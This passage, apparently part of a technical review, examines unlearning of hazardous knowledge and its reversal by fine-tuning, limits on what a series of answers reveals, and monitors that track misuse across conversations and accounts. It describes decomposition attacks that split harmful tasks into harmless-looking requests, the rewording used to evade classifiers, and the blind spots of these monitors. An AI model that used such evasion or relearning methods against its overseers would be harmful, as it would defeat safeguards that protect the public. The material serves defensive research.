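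Existing unlearning methods impair a model's knowledge of neighbouring science even when they target only hazardous material. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, applied 12 methods to the WMDP proxy questions. RMU, which distorts a model's internal response to hazardous text, was the most selective of the methods that removed a large amount of the targeted knowledge. It reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 48 per cent on the biology and cybersecurity proxies, and by 28 per cent on ordinary virology, college biology and computer security. Removing the premises of hazardous conclusions would probably impair ordinary knowledge more, because many of those premises belong to these ordinary subjects.

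*GONE* (2026), which tests unlearning with chains of two and three steps, reports a related problem. The model also became less accurate on neighbouring facts that were closely connected to the target.

### Entangled facts

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied whether such connections, which they call entanglement, predict which facts leak after unlearning. They built one graph from the Harry Potter novels and another from Wikipedia articles about US senators, linking names that appear together in the text.

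The entanglement score depends on the names in a question. Each mention adds 0.85ʰ, where h is the number of links between that name and the nearest prominent person in the graph. A question that mentions one prominent person and one person a single link away scores 1 + 0.85 = 1.85. The score measures how well connected the names in a question are, but does not measure whether one fact implies another.

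Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters answered questions with higher scores more accurately, with correlations between score and accuracy of 0.39 to 0.51. After unlearning with Who's Harry Potter, the correlations fell to between 0.16 and 0.33. After gradient ascent with a penalty for changing other answers, they became negative, from −0.14 to −0.25, so the models answered better-connected questions slightly less accurately than less connected ones.

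To test whether entanglement caused the difference, the researchers rewrote low-scoring questions to name more of the people involved. This raised accuracy from 11 to 69 per cent after Who's Harry Potter, but lowered it from 13 to 4 per cent after gradient ascent. Extra names can give a model clues, which might explain the rise but would not explain the fall.

Shah and colleagues infer that Who's Harry Potter redirects answers and leaves the underlying connections intact, while gradient ascent damages weights that many connected facts share. Their explanation fits the results, but they tested only one method of each kind. The correlations after unlearning are also weak, and the strongest accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation. A developer could use entanglement to choose which questions to test first, but not to identify a safe set of facts to remove.

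### Whether fine-tuning brings the knowledge back

Unlearning may only suppress a fact, in which case a little further training could restore it. When Ataee and Triantafillou fine-tuned their models after unlearning, accuracy on the WMDP questions recovered by 27 percentage points for RMU and 30 for a variant called Adaptive-RMU.

A rough calculation suggests that this was nearly everything the models had lost. Some of the other methods cut the model's score by 55 per cent, to the chance level of about 25 per cent correct, so the original model must have scored about 56 per cent. RMU's drop of 48 per cent would then be about 27 percentage points, and Adaptive-RMU's drop of 54 per cent would be about 30.

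Several other models regained almost nothing. Ataee and Triantafillou found that some of these had barely changed, so they had little to recover, while others had collapsed and could no longer handle ordinary text. A developer who cites resistance to fine-tuning as evidence of durable forgetting therefore also needs to show that the model forgot the material and still works.

*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data that did not contain the forgotten material could restore it, whereas a model retrained without that material should not recover it this way. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that fine-tuning on a few forgotten or related examples fully restored WMDP knowledge, while unrelated examples did not. The results are compatible if harmless data restores forgotten material only when the two are similar in some way.

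*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can restore unlearned knowledge because most unlearning methods mainly change the dominant components of a model's internal representations, roughly the directions in which they vary most. Fine-tuning easily reverses those changes, but changes to minor components last longer. A method that targets minor components allowed much less recovery on WMDP without harming unrelated abilities.

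Other recent methods have also made progress against relearning. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) resisted it better than gradient ascent and NPO, though not as well as retraining from scratch. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) changed how training updates each weight matrix. With this change, models unlearned with NPO stayed close to a model that had never trained on the material, even after fine-tuning on a tenth of it. This is the best of these results, but the attack was mild. *BLADE* (2026) reports that unlearning by two recent methods, one of them its own, still weakened after a single training pass through all the forgotten material.

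Recovery is a particular danger for a minimum cut, because the cut removes as little as possible. If Harrow Tiles removes only b, someone can reopen both paths to Jonas's client by restoring that one fact, whereas they would have to restore at least two if it had removed a, b and c. Wang and colleagues don't report a fine-tuning test, so nobody knows how long their cuts would last in a model with open weights. The removed facts are also harmless, so text that teaches them may be in any textbook, whereas O'Brien and colleagues expected good training text on hazardous biology to be hard to obtain.

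## Limiting how much a series of answers can reveal

Developers can't find and remove every supporting fact, so they may also need to limit what a model's answers reveal. An ordinary safety classifier judges each answer separately, but *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) examines what a person can conclude from all the answers together.

They distinguish a security adversary, who tries to obtain a particular forbidden output, from an inferential adversary, who wants to become more confident in a protected conclusion. The payroll snoop at Harrow Tiles, who learns Ms Ilves's salary from two permitted totals, is an inferential adversary. In the 2024 experiment, answers that mostly passed the filters still raised an outside model's confidence in protected conclusions.

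### Measuring leakage by the change in confidence

Leakage is how much a set of answers raises someone's confidence in a protected conclusion. If p_before and p_after are the probabilities that the person assigns to the conclusion before and after seeing the answers, Glukhov and colleagues define

leakage = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Suppose a snoop thinks there is a 0.1 chance that Ms Ilves earns 51,000, and the answers raise this to 0.9. The leakage is 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98 nats. An increase from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 nats.

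The difference comes from multiplying by the final confidence. Without that factor, both cases would score log 9, about 2.20 nats, even though the second snoop still thinks the figure is very unlikely and could do little with it.

Because of this weighting, a developer has to measure the total change from the person's confidence before the first answer. Suppose three answers raise that confidence from 0.001 to 0.009, then to 0.081, then to 0.729. The scores for the three separate steps add up to 1.80 nats, but the change from 0.001 to 0.729 scores 4.81 nats.

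Denning and Morgenstern's older measure counted any fall in uncertainty about the protected fact. Glukhov and colleagues count only confidence in forbidden conclusions. If the answers convince someone of a harmless conclusion, their uncertainty falls but nothing harmful has leaked.

### A guarantee about the average

A provider doesn't know in advance which answers a model will give. Glukhov and colleagues therefore average the leakage over the possible answers and add it up over all the forbidden conclusions. They call a control information censorship if, for every set of k questions and every starting belief in a collection the provider has chosen,

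expected leakage ≤ ε

The average leak can be small even when one possible answer reveals a lot, because the proofs weight each answer by how likely the asker thought it was. Suppose the only protected conclusion is that Jonas the painter works for the Aurelia hotel, and an asker thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that this is true. If the model confirms it, 6.9 nats leak, but this outcome adds only 0.007 to the average. A limit of 0.05 on the average would therefore allow the disclosure, unless the provider's collection also included people who already thought the conclusion more likely.

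### When leaks add up

Checking every possible set of k questions is impractical, so Glukhov and colleagues start from a limit of ε on each single answer. Their composition theorem gives

expected leakage of k answers ≤ kε + D

where D measures the dependence between the answers. For each answer after the first, it adds the amount of information that this answer and the earlier ones give about each other to someone who already knows the protected conclusion.

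For example, suppose Jonas's client is one of two hotels, the Aurelia or the Belmont, and the client's identity is protected in either case. Projects 12 and 14 are for one hotel each, and an asker thinks every assignment of Jonas and the hotels to the projects is equally likely. One answer gives Jonas's project number and another gives the Aurelia's. Either answer alone leaves the two hotels equally likely to be his client, so its leakage is zero. Together the answers reveal his client, and the leakage is log 2, or about 0.69 nats.

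In this case kε is zero and D is 0.69, because anyone who knows Jonas's client can work out either answer from the other. The inference channel comes entirely from the dependence term, D, so a limit on single answers would not block it.

Glukhov and colleagues state that D is zero if the answers are independent, or fully determined, once the protected conclusion is fixed. Answering the same question the same way every time does not guarantee this. For example, the two payroll totals are fixed figures, but Ms Ilves's salary does not determine them. The condition suits cases where each answer is a separate clue to the conclusion, but many inference channels combine facts that reveal little alone.

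Even when D is zero, the sum can be too low. The last step of the published proof sums over all conclusions when it should include only the forbidden ones, and this matters in the following example. Suppose Jonas's client is the Aurelia with probability 0.2, the Belmont with probability 0.4, or the Corona with probability 0.4, and only the Aurelia is protected. The asker wants to know whether the client is in the old town, which is true of the Aurelia and the Belmont, and whether it has a pool, which is true of the Aurelia and the Corona.

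A yes to either question raises the probability of the Aurelia from 0.2 to one third, and each question has an expected leakage of 0.102 nats. A yes to both identifies the Aurelia, and the pair has an expected leakage of 0.322 nats. The client determines both answers, so D is zero and the theorem gives a limit of 0.204 nats for the pair, which is too low because the expected leakage is 0.322.

The sum does work for ordinary mutual information, which counts everything the answers reveal about the client, harmless or not. A provider could limit that instead, which would also limit what the answers reveal about the protected conclusion. But the limit would also penalise answers that only make people confident of harmless things, and Glukhov and colleagues designed their measure to avoid that.

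### Randomised response

Glukhov and colleagues adapt a method that survey researchers use to protect the people they interview. For each question, a program returns the model's real answer with probability t, and otherwise returns something safe, such as a blank. If L is the most that one real answer can leak on average, the program sets

t = min(ε / L, 1)

A blank leaks nothing and a real answer leaks at most L on average, so the expected leakage is at most tL, which is no more than ε.

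Suppose one answer can leak 1.0 nat and the provider will allow 0.5 nats over ten answers. If leaks add up, each answer may leak 0.05 nats, so the program returns the real answer with probability 0.05 and a blank otherwise. Honest users get the same treatment, so if a blank is worthless to them, the model keeps 5 per cent of its usefulness. For a hundred answers with the same total limit, it would keep 0.5 per cent.

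This protection also holds only on average. Over ten questions, the chance that at least one real answer gets through is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, and that answer may reveal everything it contains.

Someone who gets a blank can also ask again. If the program makes a new random choice each time, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of a real answer. Every attempt counts as one of the k questions covered by the guarantee, so the guarantee depends on whether the provider can enforce that limit, and a person with several accounts can exceed it.

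The program could instead make the same choice whenever it gets the same question, though it would have to recognise rewordings. *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets* (2026) supports this idea with an experiment in which 60 firms each asked a language model 16 linked questions, disguising their own figures before sending them. When firms used a new random disguise for each question, an attacker recovered more of the figures as the number of questions grew. Reusing one disguise kept recovery close to the level for a single question.

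The mechanism also relies on blanks revealing nothing, which is true if the program chooses when to return them at random, without regard to the answer. If it returns blanks more often for sensitive answers, a blank, like the database auditor's refusals, becomes a clue to the answer.

Giving a less specific answer may be better than refusing to answer. *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026) compares deleting revealing sentences from organisations' public records with replacing them with true but less specific ones. Both methods hid every secret from four language-model adversaries, but the replacements changed 40 per cent fewer characters and left no obvious gap. Even so, the adversaries could approximate one hidden fact from an unchanged neighbouring sentence. Harrow Tiles could give the pay range for designers instead of Ms Ilves's salary, but would have to check what else it had published about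 her.

### What any such limit costs

Randomised response is crude, and another mechanism might do less damage. Glukhov and colleagues therefore derive a bound for every mechanism that keeps expected leakage within ε. They measure usefulness as the information an honest user gains about their own question, and show that

usefulness ≤ ε + U + P

U is how uncertain someone who knew the answer to the protected question would still be about the user's question. P is how much the model's reply reveals about permitted answers to the protected question. The inequality holds for every protected question and every starting belief in the collection, so the lowest resulting limit applies.

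Suppose Ms Ilves's exact salary is protected whatever it is, so P is zero, and let ε be 0.05. The table shows the limit for three users. Each starts with eight equally likely possibilities, and so could learn at most log 8, or 2.08 nats.

| What the user wants to know | What her salary reveals about it | U | Most the user can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her pay grade | Everything | 0 | 0.05 |
| Her job title | Narrows eight titles to two | 0.69 | 0.74 |
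| Her current project | Nothing | 2.08 | 2.08 |

The bound is mild when the user's question has little to do with the protected one, but severe when the protected answer would also answer the user's question. In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks*, the conference version of the paper, Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2025) add that replies can also remain very useful if they make adversaries more confident of permitted conclusions, but that this may be hard to arrange.

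A mild bound doesn't show that any mechanism comes close to it. If Harrow Tiles applied randomised response to every question, the user who asked about Ms Ilves's project would lose 95 per cent of the answers too. The firm could apply it only to questions about pay, but would then need to know which other questions help reveal a salary.

### What the asker already knows

The guarantee covers only people whose starting beliefs are in the provider's collection. Someone who already knows the March payroll total can work out Ms Ilves's salary from the April total alone. If the provider tries to include every possible state of knowledge, almost any fact could be all that somebody still needs to infer a secret. L would then be high for most questions, and the program would return almost nothing. The mosaic theory has the same difficulty. Leaving out some states of knowledge makes the model usable,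 but the guarantee then doesn't cover the people who have them.

Public knowledge also limits how much a model can keep secret. If job titles strongly predict salary ranges, as in an example from *Towards Sensitivity-Aware Language Models* (2026), an asker can guess a salary whatever the model does.

Comparing an asker's confidence before and after the answers is a sensible way to isolate what the model adds, but a single figure for leakage is hard to interpret when two askers start with different partial knowledge. According to *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (2025), comparing two adversaries' beliefs is meaningful only if one is known to be better informed, which provides a baseline. For example, a driver who knows the clients can't be ranked as better or worse informed than a bookkeeper who knows the salaries.

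### Why tests can't find the worst case

Even for one asker, calculating L means finding the question whose answer leaks the most. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, studied the simpler problem of whether any prompt makes a model output a secret. Checking one suspicious prompt is easy, because it only requires running the model and reading the output. But they proved that certifying that no prompt leaks the secret is co-NP-complete in general, even for a model that always gives the same output for the same prompt. No known method does this in a reasonable time for every such model.

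Some restricted designs are easier to certify. Feng and Stiller give a fast method for models in which every layer processes only short stretches of nearby text, except for a single final step that combines the whole prompt. Certification can become hard again when two layers each draw on the whole prompt, and modern language models usually have many such layers.

Their experiments show how easily a limited test can miss a leak. They examined 30 combinations of a model and a planted secret in which at least one of 4,096 prompts exposed the secret. A test of 256 randomly chosen prompts would be expected to miss every leak in 41 per cent of those combinations. Each of these leaks came directly from a single prompt, but an inferential adversary can also combine answers, and 4,096 questions form about 3.6 × 10²⁹ different sets of ten.

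*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a more demanding test. An adversary first queries a public copy of the model to learn how its harmless-looking answers vary with a secret, then asks k questions of a deployment that holds a real secret. Because the adversary sees only text, the test gives a lower bound on what someone with access to the model's internals could extract.

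A provider needs an upper bound on L. If it sets L to 1.0 because that was the largest leak it found, but an untested question leaks 2.0, randomised response allows twice the intended leakage.

### Budgets that a provider can compute

*Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides a usable disclosure budget for a single private document. It covers the case where a user wants help from a large cloud model without uploading the document. A small model on the user's device reads the document, and the large model sees only a public version of the request, such as the question alone.

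The cloud model proposes probabilities for each next token, and a program on the device shifts them towards what the document supports. The program records the size of each shift in nats. Once the total reaches the budget, the rest of the answer depends only on the cloud model's proposals. Those proposals don't depend on the document, so they provide a reference that the program can calculate. The limit on average leakage therefore holds whatever the cloud provider already believes. Budgets for separate answers about the same document add up, as in differential privacy.

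It is hard to choose a budget that leaves the answers useful. Yuan and colleagues gave the system school mathematics problems with every number hidden from the cloud model. In one run with their smallest local model, the system solved 1.3 per cent of the problems at 16 nats, 6 per cent at 32, 49 per cent at 64, and 75 per cent without a limit. Short questions about documents needed a smaller budget. On one set, the score was 0.097 without the document, 0.121 at 4 nats, 0.157 at 16, and 0.158 without a limit.

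But a budget of 16 nats is too large to guarantee that a random six-digit code stays secret, because the code contains only 13.8 nats. At 4 nats, the cloud provider's chance of guessing the code could still be as high as 34 per cent. Keeping that chance to 0.1 per cent would require a budget of about 0.006 nats. In practice the system did better than its guarantee, and never revealed the code in 48 direct questions at either 4 or 16 nats. Still, the budgets that keep answers useful seem far too large to guarantee that a short fact stays secret.

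The method would also be hard to apply to hazardous knowledge in a model's weights, because it would need a reference model that had never learned that knowledge. A model trained on filtered data might work. But if both models had learned the harmless premises, an answer that supplied one would barely differ from the reference model's answer and would count for almost nothing toward the limit.

A provider can set a simpler limit by restricting the form of the answers. If a service can return only K different messages, each message reveals at most log₂ K bits, as *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) points out. A payroll assistant that answers only "within budget" or "over budget" reveals at most one bit per answer, whatever the asker knows. But 17 such answers could identify an exact salary below 100,000 if the asker could choose the budget each time. The method suits narrow services,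 but a chatbot that writes prose has too many possible answers for this limit to be useful.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, convert leakage per answer into a minimum number of questions. If a secret has K equally likely values, each answer leaks at most I bits about it, and the attacker accepts a probability δ of being wrong, the number of questions N must satisfy

N ≥ ((1 − δ) log₂ K − 1) / I

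If δ is 0.1 and each answer leaks 0.1 bits, an attacker needs at least 170 questions to learn a six-digit code. In experiments on seven models, the number of questions adaptive attacks needed was roughly inversely proportional to the estimated leakage.

Kaneko and Baldwin also give a shorter formula, log₂(1/δ) / I, but it can't be right for every secret. A single reliable answer is enough to reveal a yes-or-no secret, yet for δ = 0.01 this formula requires at least seven. The longer formula is sound if the answers are independent once the secret is fixed, which again excludes the payroll totals. Their estimates of I are also lower bounds, so a provider who used them to set a rate limit might allow too many questions.

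### Limits without a guarantee

The case for accepting less than a guarantee is fairly strong. If Harrow Tiles knows that two monthly totals reveal a newcomer's salary, it can delay the second total until several people have joined. This closes one known channel and withholds one figure for a few months, while randomised response would withhold 95 per cent of everything. The delay does nothing about channels the firm hasn't noticed, but a guarantee that depends on a guessed L and an incomplete collection of beliefs may not cover them either.

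Telling a model to keep a secret is a much weaker control. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave seven models a secret word and asked them to write a short story. The word never appeared, but a guesser choosing between two words could use the story's theme and language to pick the right one up to 79 per cent of the time. Instructions to suppress the secret reduced the leak overall but didn't end it, and had no measurable effect on Anthropic's Opus.

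Some of this leakage is probably avoidable. *SNEAK* (2026) scored models and people on a communication task in which a message should be useful but reveal little about a secret. Messages close to the secret were more useful but leaked more than messages that gave only its general category. People combined high usefulness with much lower leakage than the models did, so models could apparently improve a good deal despite this trade-off.

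A provider can use the leakage measure to choose among targeted limits even when the measure can't supply a guarantee. The provider can record an outside model's confidence in a known protected conclusion before and after giving it the permitted answers, then repeat the test with different answers withheld. This would show which limits reduce leakage most relative to the usefulness lost, but only for the conclusions and askers that the provider thought to test. The provider could then reserve the strictest limits for series of questions that a monitor has linked to a protected conclusion.

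## Monitoring requests across a conversation, across sessions and across accounts

A bookkeeper at Harrow Tiles who asks for the March or April payroll total is doing her job. The totals can reveal Ms Ilves's salary only if the same person gets both. A stateful monitor is a program that judges each request together with earlier ones, so it can catch such a pair if it has both requests and some reason to connect them. This is easiest within one conversation and hardest across unrelated accounts.

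### Rereading the conversation at every turn

In a single conversation, the provider has every request in order. A sequential monitor is a language model that rereads the whole conversation after each new message and estimates how likely the user is to be working towards something harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the monitor flags or stops the conversation.

Chen Yueh-Han, Joshi and colleagues presented such a monitor in 2026, along with a dataset called DecomposedHarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes both and builds on them. The part of the dataset it uses has 582 harmful tasks and 583 harmless ones for agents, which are models that act through tools such as email. Each harmful task consists of three to thirteen requests (median seven) that look harmless individually. Chen and colleagues tested ten models as monitors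 and reported that a small model with a carefully written prompt beat more expensive reasoning models. They also found that harmful tasks were harder to recognise when unrelated requests came between their steps.

Pramod and colleagues turned these lists of requests into full conversations. Google's Gemma 4 wrote the assistant's replies and made up the tool results. The benchmark has about 6,200 conversations. Nearly half concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the assistant reads. The results below are only for decomposition, with Gemma 4 as the monitor.

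| Monitor | What it reads | What it judges | Ranking score | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | The assistant's latest message | The action in it | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Sequential | The whole conversation | The overall purpose | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Sequential, by action | The whole conversation | The assistant's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
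| Extract and evaluate | Quotes that a first model picks out | The assistant's behaviour | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt | User requests and tool results | The overall purpose | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |

The ranking score is the chance that a monitor gives a random harmful conversation a higher score than a random harmless one, so random guessing scores 0.5. The last two columns show results when each monitor may flag up to 10 per cent of the harmless conversations.

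Earlier messages help the monitor. On all nine models that ran both versions, the sequential monitor's ranking score was 0.033 to 0.089 better than the single-message monitor's. The monitor doesn't need to be large, since a Qwen model with only 2 billion parameters scored at least 0.90 with both sequential designs.

Allowing false alarms on 10 per cent of harmless conversations is generous, though. When Pramod and colleagues lowered the limit to 2 per cent, five of the six combinations of Gemma's three main monitors with the two threats had no usable threshold, because too many harmless conversations got the highest possible score. Chen and colleagues had found worked examples helpful, but on Gemma their prompts with such examples had the same problem even at 10 per cent, giving the top score to between 10 and 31 per cent of harmless conversations. A prompt that suits one monitor model may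 not suit another, so a provider would have to repeat the test whenever it changed models.

Rereading also takes more compute as a conversation gets longer. In a conversation with 20 messages of equal length, a single-message monitor reads at most 20 messages' worth of text, while a sequential monitor that runs after every message reads 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210. At 100 messages, the totals are 100 and 5,050. Asking the monitor to reason in writing before it gives a score takes further compute. On Gemma, this multiplied the text the monitor wrote by 49 to 80 and raised the ranking score by 0.013 to 0.036. On Qwen3.6, it multiplied the text by 38 to 113 and slightly lowered the score.

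Pramod and colleagues made the test harder by inserting a harmless request into about half the gaps between the harmful ones. For the monitors running on Gemma, the share of harmful conversations flagged fell by 1 to 5 percentage points, and ranking scores hardly changed. A monitor that sees the whole conversation can apparently handle one unrelated request for every two related ones, though a year of someone's ordinary use would be a harder test.

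### Whether the flag comes in time

A monitor that flags a harmful conversation on its first message may only be guessing. DecomposedHarm's scoring gave such a flag full credit, because it counted any flag raised up to the request that made the harmful goal achievable. Pramod and colleagues count a flag only if it falls in the "harm window", which opens when the assistant first commits to doing anything harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal.

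Suppose Harrow Tiles forbids its office assistant from working out anyone's salary, and a user wants Ms Ilves's salary sent to a rival's recruiter. At message 9, the assistant fetches two payroll totals, which any employee may see. At message 15, it says it will subtract one from the other. It agrees to email the result at message 24 and sends it at message 25. The harm window runs from message 15 to message 25, so a flag at message 4 is early and one at message 27 is late.

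The last column of the table gives the share of harmful conversations in which the first flag fell in the window. Even for the best monitor, this share was only half. Nearly all the badly timed flags were early, and late flags were no more than 3 per cent for any monitor.

These figures also overstate the monitors' performance, because the researchers chose the threshold that gave each monitor its best result on the test conversations. When they set the thresholds beforehand using other harmless conversations, the sequential monitor's share fell from 17 to 4 per cent, and it flagged 89 per cent of the harmful conversations too early. The extract-and-evaluate monitor's share fell from 50 to 38 per cent.

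An early flag can be justified. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 came during preparation, such as collecting public information about a private person. Two came at steps that were already harmful, and one had no good reason. The sequential monitor also often flagged the user's request just before the assistant's first harmful message, which counts as early because the window opens with the assistant's message. When the researchers counted only flags on the assistant's messages, the sequential monitor's best share rose from 17 to 41 per cent.

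So the timing scores depend partly on where the labels were placed. A language model placed the label that opens each window, and when another model relabelled 40 conversations, it chose the same message in only 67.5 per cent of them.

For inference control, the provider may want a flag during preparation. Once the assistant has given out both payroll totals, the user can do the subtraction on paper, so the assistant never opens a harm window. The benchmark is therefore a better test of monitors for agents than of monitors for chatbots.

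Refusals caused another kind of false alarm. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful conversations up to the assistant's first harmful step and had the assistant refuse that step instead. The sequential monitor, running on Gemma, flagged 95 per cent of these conversations and rated the refusals 9.3 out of 10 for suspicion on average. The version that judges the assistant's latest action never flagged a refusal, but it had already flagged 47 per cent of the conversations before the assistant refused.

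Pramod and colleagues count all of these as false alarms, since the assistant was about to decline anyway. That makes sense if the monitor is used only to stop the assistant, but less so if the provider tracks accounts over time, because a refused request is one of the better clues to what a user wants.

### Following one account over time

A longer history does not help a monitor that can't pick out the parts that matter. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which a coding agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that were only given more of the history missed the task, while one that kept track of suspicious details as they accumulated caught it.

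Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, applied a similar idea to user accounts. They first needed suitable test questions. Two of Anthropic's Claude models had answered more than 99.9 per cent of the WMDP proxy questions without refusing, so those questions couldn't show whether anyone had got round a safeguard.

They set three criteria for a new question. A weak model without safeguards must get it wrong, because otherwise an attacker wouldn't need a stronger model. A strong model with safeguards must refuse it, because otherwise the attacker would have no safeguards to bypass. Strong models without such safeguards must be able to answer it, which rules out the possibility that an attack failed because the question was impossible.

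Few questions met all three. The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP questions into 4,800 candidates. Strong models agreed on the answer to 4,042 of them, and safety-trained models refused 1,227 of those. After the researchers removed the questions that weak models could answer, only 50 biology questions remained. The answer key consists of the answers the strong models agreed on, so it may contain mistakes that all of those models made.

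Brown and colleagues define misuse uplift as the share of questions that a weak model answers correctly with a strong model's help, minus the share it answers correctly alone. Alone, the weak model did little better than chance. When it could send GPT-5 up to twelve harmless-looking queries per question, it answered 50.6 per cent correctly. GPT-5 answered only 1.3 per cent correctly when asked the same questions directly, because it refused nearly all of them. The uplift was smaller on a set of cybersecurity questions.

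The harmless-looking questions were hard to detect one at a time. Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, had a ranking score of 0.60 on them and 0.71 on jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into answering what it would normally refuse. After the researchers trained it on examples made by the same methods, the scores rose to 0.76 and 0.89. The test was demanding because the harmless requests in the comparison also came from advanced biology questions.

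To judge a user instead of a single request, Brown and colleagues had a program score every request in the user's history and keep the 30 most suspicious. Another model reads these together and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the system denies the user's later requests. The program doesn't just keep the most recent requests because a classifier can take in only a limited number, fewer than 100 in this study, and a run of ordinary requests would soon push out the older ones.

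Suppose a snoop makes 400 requests to Harrow Tiles's assistant over a year, and 8 of them concern payroll. If the 8 are evenly spread, the latest 100 requests include about two of them. A buffer for the 30 most suspicious requests could hold all 8. If 5 per cent of the 392 harmless requests scored higher than the payroll ones, they would take up about 20 places, and the buffer would still have room for all 8. But if the snoop had made 800 harmless requests, about 40 would score higher, and they would fill the buffer.

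Reading the buffer raised the retrained Llama Guard's ranking score from 0.76 to 0.79, and that of Llama 3 70B, a larger general model, from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model seems to have gained more because it is better at recognising patterns across requests. But large numbers of harmless requests still made false alarms much more common with every classifier tested. The users were also artificial, each made up of 10 to 400 randomly drawn prompts, so the results are weak evidence of how the classifiers would perform on accounts whose owners have steady jobs and habits.

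### Linking requests from separate sessions

A monitor of this kind needs users to keep the same account. Liao and colleagues, whose theorem on the risk from combined answers came up earlier, also designed a monitor without this requirement. It searches past requests for ones that seem to serve the same purpose as the new request, then has a classifier judge them together.

Ordinary search by meaning is poorly suited to this because requests with one purpose may have little in common on the surface. Such search relies on an encoder, a model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. Liao and colleagues give the harmless example of a robotics project, where someone might ask about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. They therefore trained a small encoder, with 22 million parameters, on pairs of requests from the same task. Training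 made the lists more similar for requests in the same pair and less similar for requests from different tasks.

They tested the system on requests from Chen and colleagues' data, which another model had reworded to make the match less obvious. The classifier was Qwen3-8B. In the table, precision is the share of flagged requests that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful requests that the classifier flagged.

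| Past requests given to the classifier | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The nearest one | 0.917 | 0.521 |
| The nearest three | 0.925 | 0.661 |
| The nearest five | 0.913 | 0.741 |
| Five chosen at random from the same task | 0.940 | 0.768 |

Adding neighbours raised recall considerably and barely lowered precision. The special training also helped, but less, since the same encoder without it reached a recall of 0.680 with five neighbours. In the last row, every neighbour came from the right task, which required information that a real provider wouldn't have. The classifier still missed 23 per cent of harmful requests, which suggests that better retrieval would add little once there are five neighbours. A larger classifier didn't solve this, as Qwen3-14B had a precision of 0.953 but a recall of only 0.585 with five retrieved neighbours.

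Precision depends on the share of tested requests that are harmful. If half of them were, a precision of 0.913 and a recall of 0.741 would mean that the system wrongly flagged about 7 per cent of harmless requests. In ordinary use, where almost all requests are harmless, most flags would be wrong at the same error rate.

Liao and colleagues also tested the search on its own with a more realistic bank of 50,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They added the requests from their test tasks and found that the nearest match to each one came from the same task in 95.7 per cent of cases. Adding the requests from 24 competing tasks lowered this to 91.0 per cent. Adding five lookalikes for every test request, similar in subject but different in purpose, lowered it to 77.2 per cent. Unrelated requests therefore interfered little with the search, but a real provider's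 bank would contain many lookalikes.

The average also combines very different results for harmless and harmful requests. With the competing tasks and lookalikes both in the bank, the five encoders in the comparison found a correct match for 88.0 to 95.7 per cent of the harmless test requests, but for only 51.3 to 62.2 per cent of the harmful ones, which are the requests the monitor is meant to connect. The researchers didn't run the classifier on this bank, so the whole system's precision and recall there are unknown.

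### Ten malicious users in a million

Suppose a provider has a million users, of whom ten are malicious. Its monitor flags 75 per cent of malicious users and 1 per cent of harmless ones. It therefore flags 7.5 malicious users on average, along with 1 per cent of the other 999,990, or about 10,000 people. The share of flags that are right is

7.5 / (7.5 + 9,999.9) ≈ 0.00075

or about 1 in 1,300. The monitor isn't a bad one by the standards of these studies. Its recall is about the same as that of Liao and colleagues' system, and most of the main Gemma monitors couldn't get their false alarms down even to 2 per cent. The flags are nearly all wrong because there are 100,000 harmless users for every malicious one.

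The table shows what happens if the monitor still catches 75 per cent of malicious users but makes fewer mistakes about the rest.

| Harmless users flagged | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 1 in 1,300 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 in 130 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1 in 14 |
| 0.001% | 10 | 3 in 7 |

Pramod and colleagues report how many harmful conversations a monitor catches at a fixed rate of false alarms, because scores that include precision depend on the proportion of harmful cases, which a benchmark's makers choose.

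A monitor that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless conversations can wrongly flag a much larger share of users. If its mistakes were independent, someone with 100 harmless conversations would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one flag.

A provider would normally have people check the flags before closing any accounts. If each check took ten minutes, 10,000 flags would take about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks for one person, to find seven or eight malicious users. Reviewers who see more than a thousand false alarms for every real case may also start to dismiss flags too quickly.

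A second automatic check could reduce reviewers' workload. If it kept 90 per cent of the correct flags and 1 per cent of the wrong ones, reviewers would get about 107 cases, nearly 7 of them correctly flagged. But this assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and a payroll clerk who looks suspicious to one monitor will probably look suspicious to another that reads the same requests.

Monitoring a smaller group may work better. Suppose all ten malicious users are among the 10,000 people who ask about payroll. If the monitor ignores everyone else and its error rates stay the same, it produces about 100 wrong flags instead of 10,000, and 1 flag in 14 is right. The error rates would probably change, though, because everyone in this group asks the kind of question that sets off the monitor. The provider would also need to know in advance which conclusion it was protecting, as with the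 targeted limits on answers in the previous section.

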